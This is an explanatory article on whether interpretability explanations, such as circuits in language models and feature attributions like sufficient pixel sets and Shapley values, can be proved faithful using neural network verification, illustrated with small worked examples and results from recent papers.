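# Can interpretability explanations come with provable guarantees of faithfulness?

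## What would it mean to prove that an explanation is faithful?

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a neural network produces its outputs. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training rather than a programmer, so reading the code doesn't explain its outputs. Many methods produce explanations after the fact, and researchers mostly check them on a sample of inputs. A smaller line of work borrows from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, and tries to prove that an explanation holds for every input in a stated range, or for an entire task.

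Some explanations concern the input. A feature attribution selects or scores an input's features (pixels, words, measurements) by their contribution to one prediction. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that sorts landscape photographs by biome. It labels one photograph "savannah", and the explanation is that the picture contains a zebra.

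Other explanations describe a network's internals. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposes a much-studied circuit for how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another. Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

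Either sort of explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. An explanation can easily be plausible but unfaithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written justifications will produce fluent reasons that may have no connection to the model's computation. In their worst case, a judge trusts a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They argue that human opinion cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone able to judge the match would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

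Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that anyone would find a strictly faithful explanation. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some possible input. They asked for graded measures of faithfulness instead, and suggested grading by region of the input space. Their argument applies to proofs too, but a proof can fix a region and a margin of error, and rule out any larger disagreement inside that region.

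### The usual test, and what it misses

The usual test of a feature attribution is erasure, which means deleting the features that the explanation ranks highest and expecting the prediction to change, or deleting the lowest-ranked ones and expecting it to stay the same. Dasgupta and colleagues use a related measure. If "contains a zebra" is the explanation for labelling one photograph "savannah", they measure the share of other zebra photographs that get the same label. That share depends on which photographs the model is given, so explanations of an animal recogniser that ignore marsupials may do well in North America and badly in Australia.

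Researchers test circuits by patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting some of a network's activations, the numbers its components pass along, with activations saved from a run on a different input. They overwrite everything outside the circuit and check whether the circuit alone still gives the network's answer. The replacement values can also be zeros or averages over many inputs. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the grammar but remove the information about which name plays which role. They scored the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" as the difference between the two names' logits (the raw scores behind the model's probabilities). The full model averaged 3.56 and the circuit fell short of that by 0.46, so they credited the circuit with 87% of the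 model's performance.

That 87% depends partly on how the test is run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reran it with variations that all look reasonable. Patching single connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to a median well above 100%, while patching with activations from another sentence instead of averages lowered it. The choice of patched values can also change which of two circuits scores better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equally sized circuits for a task about years and counts how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on held-out behaviour. This happened in 4.4% of pairs when the patched values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

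Averages can also hide large variation between inputs. Miller and colleagues found that the Mary-and-John circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this variation is largely benign. The score divides the circuit's effect by the model's, so a small discrepancy becomes a huge percentage when a change of input barely affects the model.

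That probably explains the most extreme figures, but it doesn't explain the results in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which involve no such division. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* uses KL divergence, which is zero when the circuit and the model assign the same probabilities to every next word and grows as their probabilities diverge. Across a million combinations of sentence and patched-in sentence, the Mary-and-John circuit's divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 at worst. Many of the worst sentences involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. However, the test was harsher than earlier ones because it paired sentences more freely, and a circuit for comparing years did much better. Its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

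A network small enough to check by hand shows how a sample can miss a failure next door. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and let

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

ReLU, a standard nonlinear step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a network computes a sum unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and a difference unit, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and outputs the first minus the second. A proposed circuit keeps only the sum unit and replaces the difference unit's output with zero. The circuit matches the network exactly wherever x₁ ≤ x₂, including at (0.2, 0.6), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.30, 0.31). They disagree wherever x₁ > x₂ and both units are active. At (1, 0), for example, the network outputs 0 and the circuit outputs 1.

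This failure covers half the square, so uniform random sampling would expose it within a few draws. Failures in larger networks can cover a far smaller share of the inputs. If an explanation fails on one input in a thousand, a test on a thousand random inputs misses the failure about 37% of the time, and no finite number of draws brings that chance to zero.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) selected circuits in small image networks by testing them on sampled inputs, then checked whether each circuit stayed within the permitted difference throughout a small neighbourhood of those inputs. 46.5% of the circuits did on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but only 9.5% did on TaxiNet, a set of images for guiding a taxiing aircraft. The circuits they built with a proof at every step all stayed within the permitted difference, as the proofs guaranteed,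 and were only slightly larger.

### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee about an explanation has four parts: a claim, an input region over which the claim holds, a tolerance δ for the largest difference it allows, and a strength of assurance. Hadad and colleagues state theirs for circuits roughly as follows, where Z is the region, f_G the whole network and f_C the circuit with everything outside it patched to fixed values:

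|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in Z.

Changing any part of the guarantee can change whether it is true. In the toy network, the claim that the sum unit alone reproduces f is true over the whole square with δ = 1 but false with δ = 0.5. Over the half where x₁ ≤ x₂, it is true with δ = 0. Patching the difference unit with 0.5 instead of zero makes the claim true over the whole square with δ = 0.5, but the agreement on that half is no longer exact. For a feature attribution, the claim is often that fixing certain features keeps the predicted class the same however the others vary. All of these claims are about outputs, and two computations can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms.

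Assurance comes in three strengths. A worst-case proof covers every input in the region, with no exceptions and no probability attached.

A certificate can instead hold with high probability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses randomized smoothing, a technique that takes the most common answer over many randomly disturbed copies of an input. It uses how often that answer appears to calculate a radius within which the answer cannot change, with confidence of at least 1 − α. α is the chance that the random draws were misleading, not the share of inputs on which the claim may fail.

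Other high-probability results do leave out a share of inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove how many random samples a researcher needs to bound most of a circuit's errors. With 1,282 samples, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 96th-percentile error is at or above the true 95th percentile. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% probability, takes 31,236 samples. Even that bound doesn't cover the worst 0.1% of inputs, which may be the ones that matter for a safety claim.

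The weakest assurance is a sampled estimate with no stated error, which is the norm for circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation and observe that researchers seldom report uncertainty with their results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates that resampling alone can separate two faithfulness scores for the same circuit by a median of 5.6 percentage points.

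### How a verifier reaches a proof

Worst-case proofs come from a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output meets a given condition for every input in a given region. It may return a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false statement, though it may still fail to certify a true one. In the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, a correct answer earned 10 points, no answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner was α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Hadad and colleagues used for their circuits. In practice, a proof may not hold for the network as run, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers run networks in rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues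 warn that cases very close to the boundary can change with the details of execution.

Claims about explanations can be written in the form a verifier handles, which is that a computed quantity stays non-negative over a region. For example, "circuit and network differ by at most δ" means that δ minus their difference is never negative. The toy network f can stand in for that quantity. Its true range on the unit square is 0 to 2, so f ≥ 0 is true, and the question is whether a verifier can prove it.

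The basic technique is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, each quantity carries only a lowest and a highest value:

- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the sum unit does too.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the difference unit lies between 0 and 1.
- f is the sum unit minus the difference unit, so it lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

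These bounds are correct, but they don't prove f ≥ 0. For f to reach −1, the sum unit would have to be 0 while the difference unit is 1. The sum is 0 only at (0, 0) and the difference is 1 only at (1, 0), so no input gives both, but the interval bounds don't account for the two units depending on the same inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) calls this a false alarm, an apparent violation that no real input produces.

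Linear bound propagation bounds each unit by linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers, so it keeps some of the missing information about how the units depend on the inputs. The sum unit's input is never negative here, so the unit equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The difference unit bends at zero, and the tightest straight line above it is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Subtracting that line from the sum gives f ≥ x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2, which is −1/2 at the origin, so the bound is closer but still not a proof.

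Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases, bounding each case separately, and splitting again wherever the bounds are still too loose. Here it helps to split on the sign of x₁ − x₂, because the difference unit bends where x₁ = x₂. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the difference unit is 0 and f = x₁ + x₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Neither expression is ever negative on the square, and the two cases cover it, so f ≥ 0 everywhere on the square.

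| Part of the square | Interval bounds on f | Linear bounds on f | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −1 to 2 | −1/2 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

Plain intervals still give −1 in the half where x₁ ≥ x₂ because they treat the two units as unrelated. Linear bounds are exact there because they introduce no error in a chain of purely linear steps, as Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP*.

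A verifier can also split the input region, which is the other kind of split that *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes. This works poorly with plain intervals on this example. With boxes of side h, the verifier can prove only that f ≥ −h, so a million boxes give f ≥ −0.001, and no finite number of boxes is enough to prove f ≥ 0.

The same procedure can also refute a condition. Zhang and colleagues work through another small network on the unit square, where the bounds raise a false alarm on the whole problem and again on both halves of the first split. After the next split, two cases pass, one raises a false alarm, and one contains a real input that violates the condition. That input is enough to refute the condition, whereas a proof would require every case to pass. If the signs of n units are undecided, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations to check, which is a large part of why verification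 takes so much more computation as networks get bigger.

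## Can a proof show that a few input features are enough to fix a prediction?

The most studied guarantee for feature attributions is sufficiency. A set of input features is sufficient for a prediction if holding those features at their current values keeps the prediction the same, whatever the other features do within a stated region. Write x for the input, S for the set of features and Z for the region. Then S is sufficient when

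class(z) = class(x) for every z in Z with zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S.

In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), Z is the whole input domain, so each feature outside S can take any value in its allowed range. Most work on neural networks uses a smaller region. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) include only inputs within a distance ε of x. In their experiments, each feature outside S can move up or down by at most ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, a pixel outside S can change by at most 1% of the full range.

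The set of all features is always sufficient, because fixing them all leaves nothing to vary, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. It is a smallest set if no sufficient set has fewer features. Every smallest set is minimal, but a minimal set can have many more features than a smallest one.

The idea comes from logic. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) explained classifiers using prime implicants, which are minimal combinations of conditions that guarantee a formula is true. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used automated reasoning programs to compute similar combinations for neural networks and called them abductive explanations. Later researchers restricted the guarantee to nearby inputs, first for text and then for images.

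Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, looks for nearly sufficient sets by sampling. It varies the other features at random and accepts a set if the prediction almost always stays the same. Bassan and colleagues used a verifier to check the sets that Anchors produced for 100 images from each of three datasets. Only 25% of the sets were sufficient on MNIST (handwritten digits), 17% on GTSRB (traffic signs) and 3% on CIFAR-10. The other sets may still meet the Anchors criterion, which requires only that the prediction usually stay the same. Anchors is also much faster, taking around a second or less per image, while the verified sets took two minutes for a digit and nearly three hours for a traffic sign.

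### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find a minimal set is to start with everything fixed and free one feature at a time:

1. Fix every feature at its current value.
2. Free one feature, along with any features freed earlier.
3. Run the verifier to find out whether the prediction can now change.
4. If it can't change, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.
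5. Move on to the next feature, until each has had one turn.

Suppose a rule approves a loan if the applicant has an income (x₁) and either collateral (x₂) or a guarantor (x₃), written x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃). The applicant has all three, so the input is (1,1,1) and the output is 1. The algorithm, in this example, tries x₃ first.

| Feature tried | Features free during the check | Can the output change? | Decision |
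|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | x₃ | No, since x₁ = x₂ = 1 | Free x₃ |
| x₂ | x₂, x₃ | Yes, at (1,0,0) | Keep x₂ |
| x₁ | x₁, x₃ | Yes, at (0,1,1) | Keep x₁ |

The result is {x₁, x₂}, so income and collateral are enough, with or without a guarantor. If the algorithm tests x₂ before x₃, it frees x₂ and returns {x₁, x₃} instead. Both sets are correct and minimal.

One pass over the features is enough to make the set minimal if the verifier settles every check. The algorithm keeps a feature only when freeing it lets the prediction change, and that change stays possible because later steps can only free more features. If the verifier runs out of time on a check, the algorithm has to keep the feature. The final set is then still sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

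The order can matter much more than it does here. Consider x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND … AND x₁₀₀) with every input equal to 1. The set {x₁} is sufficient. But if the algorithm tries x₁ first, it frees x₁ and then has to keep the other 99 features, which form a minimal set.

### What would have to change

Conversely, a contrastive set is a set of features that could flip the prediction if they changed while all the others stayed the same. The loan rule has two minimal contrastive sets, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. The applicant would lose the loan without the income, or without both the collateral and the guarantor.

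A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If it shared none with some contrastive set, all the features in that contrastive set would be free to change, and some change to them would flip the prediction. Conversely, if a set isn't sufficient, some change to the features outside it flips the prediction, and the changed features form a contrastive set that shares no features with it.

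A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets. In the loan example, the minimal contrastive sets are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. Their minimal hitting sets are the minimal sufficient sets {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, whose minimal hitting sets are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} again.

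This duality gives a method for finding a smallest sufficient set. The method starts with the empty set, running the verifier with no features fixed. The verifier might find that losing x₁ flips the output, so {x₁} is contrastive. The smallest set that hits it is {x₁}, but with only x₁ fixed the verifier finds the input (1,0,0), so {x₂, x₃} is also contrastive. The next candidate, {x₁, x₂}, passes. It is a smallest sufficient set because every sufficient set has to hit both contrastive sets and no single feature does. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm of this type as an exact baseline.

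### From logic formulas to neural networks

On a neural network, each check in the deletion algorithm is a full verification problem, and a digit image with 784 pixels needs up to 784 checks. Bassan and Katz (2023) reduced the work by reusing earlier results. VeriX, published the same year by Wu, Wu and Barrett, first tries to free the pixels that affect the output least, since those attempts are the most likely to succeed. Its 2024 successor, VeriX+, tries to free a batch of pixels at once and splits the batch in half if the verifier can't prove that the prediction stays the same when those pixels vary.

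De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared the two search strategies using the same verifier and pixel order. On a digit network with two layers of 10 neurons, deleting pixels one at a time took 183 seconds per image, and deleting them in batches took 65 seconds. Both strategies returned the same sets, which averaged 71 pixels. De Palma et al. also note that VeriX and VeriX+ could find truly minimal sets only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs.

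**Abstraction and refinement.** Bassan and colleagues speed up the checks by running most of them on a smaller network. They replace groups of neurons that behave alike over the region with the interval of values those neurons could have contributed to the next layer. The smaller network then outputs an interval for each class, which always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the predicted class must also score highest in the original network. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original.

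The reverse can fail, as their small example with three input features and two classes shows. The example uses a simplified merging rule, but the logic is the same. The original network predicts class 2, and fixing feature 3 alone guarantees that prediction.

| Fixed features | Network | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | All three hidden neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Yes |
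| 3 only | All three hidden neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | No, the ranges overlap |
| 3 only | Two hidden neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |

When a check fails on the small network, the algorithm runs the apparent counterexample through the original. If the original changes its prediction too, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise the merging caused a false alarm, and the algorithm restores some neurons and repeats the check. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at a time. The method cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST and from about 6.5 to 2.8 hours on GTSRB. Given enough time, it reaches the same set as ordinary deletion. With a limit of 100 seconds, it narrowed the digit explanations to 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for deletion on the full network.

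Ordinary deletion keeps a feature in the explanation if the verifier either finds a counterexample or runs out of time, so a reader can't tell necessary features from unsettled ones. De Palma and colleagues' **verifier-optimal explanations** sort features into three groups instead: invariants, which the verifier proves can vary without changing the prediction; counterfactuals, for which it finds a change in the prediction; and unknowns, for which it runs out of time. Unknowns count as part of the explanation but stay free to vary in later checks, which enlarges the region the verifier searches and makes counterexamples easier to find.

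Their example is a breast cancer classifier with nine features. Ordinary deletion frees x₁ to x₅, finds a counterexample for x₆, times out on x₇, frees x₈ and times out on x₉. Its explanation is {x₆, x₇, x₉}, which includes x₇ and x₉ only because of the timeouts. The new method marks x₇ as unknown, leaves it free while testing x₈ and x₉, and finds counterexamples for both. Its explanation is larger, {x₆, x₇, x₈, x₉}, but only x₇ is unsettled.

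The larger set is still sufficient, but it includes x₈, which the ordinary method had proved could vary as long as x₇ stayed fixed. A "counterfactual" label therefore means that the feature can flip the prediction together with features whose own status may be unsettled, not that every sufficient set needs it.

The change helps most on large networks. For a digit network with about 230,000 ReLUs, ordinary deletion took four hours per image and returned 452 pixels without finding any counterexamples. The verifier-optimal version took 74 minutes and returned 457 pixels, 207 of them counterfactuals and 249 unknowns. These averages come from only three images. The split between counterfactuals and unknowns also depends on how the program searches. De Palma and colleagues' improved search starts from the input that came closest to being a counterexample in the previous search and varies only the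 newly freed pixel. Without it, checking one pixel at a time found only 142 counterfactuals on the same images.

**Freeing features in batches.** Two features that can each vary alone without changing the prediction may still change it when they vary together, as x₂ and x₃ do in the loan example. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles this by using linear bounds to limit how much each freed feature could help each rival class. A batch of features can be freed at once if, for every rival class, the sum of their bounds is no more than the predicted class's guaranteed lead over that class.

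In one of their examples, the budgets are 10 against class 1 and 20 against class 2. Freeing each of three features would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of these budgets. The first and third together use (5, 11), so both can be freed. Adding the second would use 12 against class 1, which is over the budget of 10, so it stays fixed for now. The program then recalculates the bounds over the smaller region that remains, which often lets it free more features.

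On a convolutional digit network, FAME's sets averaged 122 pixels and took 5.6 seconds to find, while VeriX+'s averaged 160 pixels and took 57 seconds. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME was about ten times faster, but its sets were slightly larger, at 333 pixels against 313. FAME's bounds can miss pixels that could be removed, so its sets may not be minimal. Using an exact verifier to reduce the digit sets further brought their average size down to 114 pixels and the total time up to 34 seconds.

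The table gives results for digit images, which have 784 pixels. The values of ε differ, so the set sizes don't rank the methods.

| Source | Network | ε | Pixels in the set | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues | Fully connected, layers of 200 neurons | 0.01 | 204 at the 100-second limit | 122 s to finish |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Convolutional | 0.05 | 122 | 5.6 s |
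| De Palma and colleagues | Two layers of 10 neurons | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s |
| De Palma and colleagues | Two layers of 50 neurons | 0.2 | 83 | 48 s |
| De Palma and colleagues | Convolutional, about 230,000 ReLUs | 0.25 | 457 | 74 min |

### Explanations that relate features to each other

A sufficient set can only fix features at exact values, so it can't express a relationship between features that determines the prediction. Suppose a network predicts "high" exactly when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, with both features between 0 and 1, and the input is (0.8, 0.8). Fixing either feature at 0.8 isn't enough to guarantee the prediction, because the other could be 0. The only sufficient set therefore contains both features and covers a single point, whereas the formula x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 also guarantees the prediction and covers half the domain.

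In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) compute formulas of this kind. A solver first proves that the network can't give the input a different class. A technique called Craig interpolation then uses the proof to derive a condition that the given input meets. Every input that meets this condition gets the same class.

One test compared minimal sufficient sets with the interpolation method on a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features. The sufficient sets left 38% of the features free on average and needed 13 solver calls. The interpolation method fixed no feature at its exact value and needed one call, which took 0.04 seconds. However, its formulas averaged 51 inequalities, compared with about 8 conditions for the sufficient sets. On a digit network with 200 hidden neurons, most versions of the method gave 209 inequalities,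 and the most permissive one gave more than 67,000. Attempts to simplify these longer formulas timed out. The interpolation method's guarantee covers more inputs, but people would need further tools to read formulas that long.

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the approach to networks with up to 14 layers. They fix selected neurons in the on or off state each has at the given input, so the solver does not have to consider both cases. To keep the proof valid, they add those states to the explanation as conditions. They choose the neurons by comparing the input with a nearby one that gets a different class, and leave free any neuron whose state differs between the two. The method is faster and handles deeper networks, but its explanations are no easier to read because the formulas are still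 large and complex.

### Objections about size, choice and ε

The most obvious complaint is that the sets are too large to explain anything. A list of 457 pixels, for example, covers 58% of a digit image. De Palma and colleagues concede this about ordinary sufficient sets on large networks, so they highlight the counterfactual pixels, which in one example show how the digit could turn into another. Some of the excess comes from the verifier, because every timeout adds a pixel that might not be needed. But a large set can also be accurate and informative about the network, because no small set is sufficient when small changes to many different groups of pixels can flip the prediction.

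Another response is to prove a weaker claim. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, point out that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 kph sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. In their method, ViTaX, the user names one wrong class. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect a switch to that class, then searches for the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can vary by ε without the named class overtaking the correct one. The output is this set of pixels that may change, and the remaining pixels form a sufficient set for the weaker claim "not 60 kph", though the prediction could still change to a third class.

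Another problem is that one prediction can have many minimal sets. On a traffic-sign network with two layers of 50 neurons, the average explanation grew from 287 pixels to 852 when De Palma and colleagues changed only the order in which they tried the pixels. Someone shown one minimal set might take it for *the* reason behind the prediction, but which set they see depends at least partly on arbitrary choices in the algorithm. Whether a sufficient set identifies the real cause is a separate question.

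By the duality with contrastive sets, a feature belongs to every sufficient set exactly when changing that feature alone can flip the prediction. In the loan example, this is true of income (x₁) but not of x₂ or x₃, so income is indispensable and the other two can replace each other. Checking this takes one verifier run per feature, with the other features held fixed. If no single pixel can flip the prediction for an image, however, the list of indispensable pixels is empty.

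One could instead require a smallest sufficient set. Finding one is usually infeasible for general networks, but Refaeli and colleagues do so for a restricted type whose output is a sum of small networks, each reading only a few features. When these groups of features don't overlap, the largest drop that the free features can cause in the predicted class's score is the sum of the largest drops that each group can cause. A set is sufficient exactly when this total is no greater than the score's distance from the decision threshold, so an optimisation program can search for the fewest features to fix.

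On HELOC, a credit dataset, the smallest sets averaged 21% of the features, while sets found by deletion averaged 55% or 62%, depending on the order. Those deletion runs took around 50 minutes on average, and some may have run out of time before reaching a minimal set. On a diabetes dataset, where deletion took about a minute, the gap was much smaller, with averages of 8.8% for the smallest sets and 9.7% or 11.6% for deletion. When deletion can finish and uses a sensible order, its sets may be close to the smallest. There can also be more than one smallest set, as in the loan example.

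The dependence on ε is harder to remove. Return to the network that predicts "high" when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, at the input (0.8, 0.8). The sum is 1.6, so it can fall by 0.6 before the prediction changes. If both features are free, the sum can fall by 2ε, and if only one is free, it can fall by ε. The smallest sufficient set therefore depends on ε as follows:

- up to ε = 0.3, it is empty;
- above 0.3 and up to 0.6, it contains one feature, and either will do;
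- above 0.6, it contains both.

The network and the input are the same in all three cases. A set that is sufficient for one ε is also sufficient for any smaller ε, so the smallest set can only stay the same size or grow as ε increases. An explanation may therefore be short only because the researcher allowed the other features to change very little. Bassan and colleagues used an ε of 0.01 for digits and traffic signs but 0.001 for CIFAR-10, because their CIFAR-10 network was not very robust.

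Users can choose ε based on the application, for instance from a sensor's known error, so that the region contains the disturbances they care about. Refaeli and colleagues also report results without ε, letting free features take any allowed value. This avoids choosing a number, but for images the region then includes a vast number of pixel patterns that no camera would produce.

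## Can importance scores such as Shapley values be given proven bounds?

A sufficient set either contains a feature or leaves it out, so it can't show how much one feature matters compared with another. Many feature attributions instead give every feature a score, and Shapley values are among the most widely used. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. For a neural network, the members are the input features and the gain is the network's output. Lundberg and Lee published the best-known version, SHAP, in 2017.

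The definition needs a value function v(S), which gives the output when only the features in S have their actual values. A network can't run with features missing, so the other features need substitute values. The simplest method takes these from a baseline, a fixed reference input such as an all-black image.

Now start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature switches, averaged over all possible orders. With n features, the formula is

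φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain feature i. The difference on the right is feature i's contribution to S. The fraction is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i.

Suppose a model computes f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with the input (1,1) and the baseline (0,0). Then v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 2, v({2}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 4. Feature 1 adds 2 if it switches first and 3 if it switches second, so its score is the average, 2.5. Feature 2 adds 1 if it switches first and 2 if it switches second, so its score is 1.5. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, which is 4 here.

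Computing a Shapley value directly from its definition requires a sum over subsets of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. That is about a million for 20 features and more than 10¹⁸ for 60. Exact formulas avoid this sum for some models, such as decision trees. A general shortcut for neural networks is unlikely because computing their Shapley values is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic formula.

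### Bounding the sum without listing every subset

Verified SHAP, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, uses a verifier's techniques to bound the sum. It groups subsets into branches and uses bound propagation to find limits on a feature's contribution that hold for every subset in a branch. Each subset is represented as a list of zeros and ones, where 1 means a feature takes its actual value and 0 means it takes its baseline value. Bound propagation works on continuous ranges, so the algorithm lets each entry vary between 0 and 1. Limits that hold over this larger set also hold for the real subsets, which it contains.

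For feature 1 in the example, the search starts with a single branch in which feature 2 may be on or off. The output lies between 2 and 4 with feature 1 on, and between 0 and 1 with it off. Interval bounds allow feature 2 to take different values in the two outputs, so they put the contribution, and therefore the score, between 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 0 = 4. Splitting on feature 2 gives one branch with feature 2 off, where the contribution is 2, and one with it on, where the contribution is 3. Each branch has weight 1/2, so the score is exactly 2.5.

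In general, suppose a branch has fixed s features as on or off, and r of them are on. Its weight is

1 / [ (s + 1) × C(s, r) ],

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features from s. This is the probability that, in a random order, the r "on" features come before feature i and the other fixed features come after it. Feature i is equally likely to take any of the s + 1 places among them, and every choice of r features to come before it is equally likely. The weight doesn't depend on how many features remain unfixed, so the algorithm never has to list the subsets in a branch. Multiplying each branch's lower limit by its weight and adding up the results gives a lower bound on the score, and the upper limits give an upper bound in the same way.

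The algorithm saves work by not splitting branches further once their contribution is known exactly. Suppose there is a third feature, and the search for feature 1's score has split on feature 2. With feature 2 off, the lower and upper limits are both 2, so feature 1 contributes exactly 2 whatever feature 3 does. This branch needs no more splitting and adds 1/2 × 2 = 1 to the score. With feature 2 on, the limits are 3 and 5, so the score lies between 2.5 and 3.5. The algorithm splits only this branch. If it finds a contribution of 3 with feature 3 off (weight 1/6) and 4.5 with feature 3 on (weight 1/3), the score is 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3. The search has covered four subsets with three branches, and it can save far more work when there are many features.

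A branch finishes early when the network is linear over all the inputs it covers, because a feature of a linear function contributes the same amount to every subset. A fully linear model therefore needs only one branch. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, so splitting can eventually place a branch within one piece, and the limits are already tight where the network is nearly linear. On a mushroom dataset, exact scores took 25 seconds for a small ReLU network and 670 seconds for one with tanh units, which are curved. But a network with Swish units, which are also curved, took only 70 seconds, so curvature isn't the only factor.

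### How far the bounds reach

Boetius and colleagues compared their method with ExactSHAP, a routine in the standard SHAP software that evaluates every subset. They averaged v(S) over 100 background inputs instead of using one baseline, and stopped each run after ten minutes. The table gives median times for ten inputs per dataset. "Within 10%" means half the gap between a score's bounds is at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of time or memory.

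| Dataset | Features | ExactSHAP | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Verified SHAP, within 1% | Verified SHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Car data | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
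| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Verified SHAP thus found exact scores with up to 2²⁵ subsets (about 34 million) and bounds within 10% with up to 2⁶⁰.

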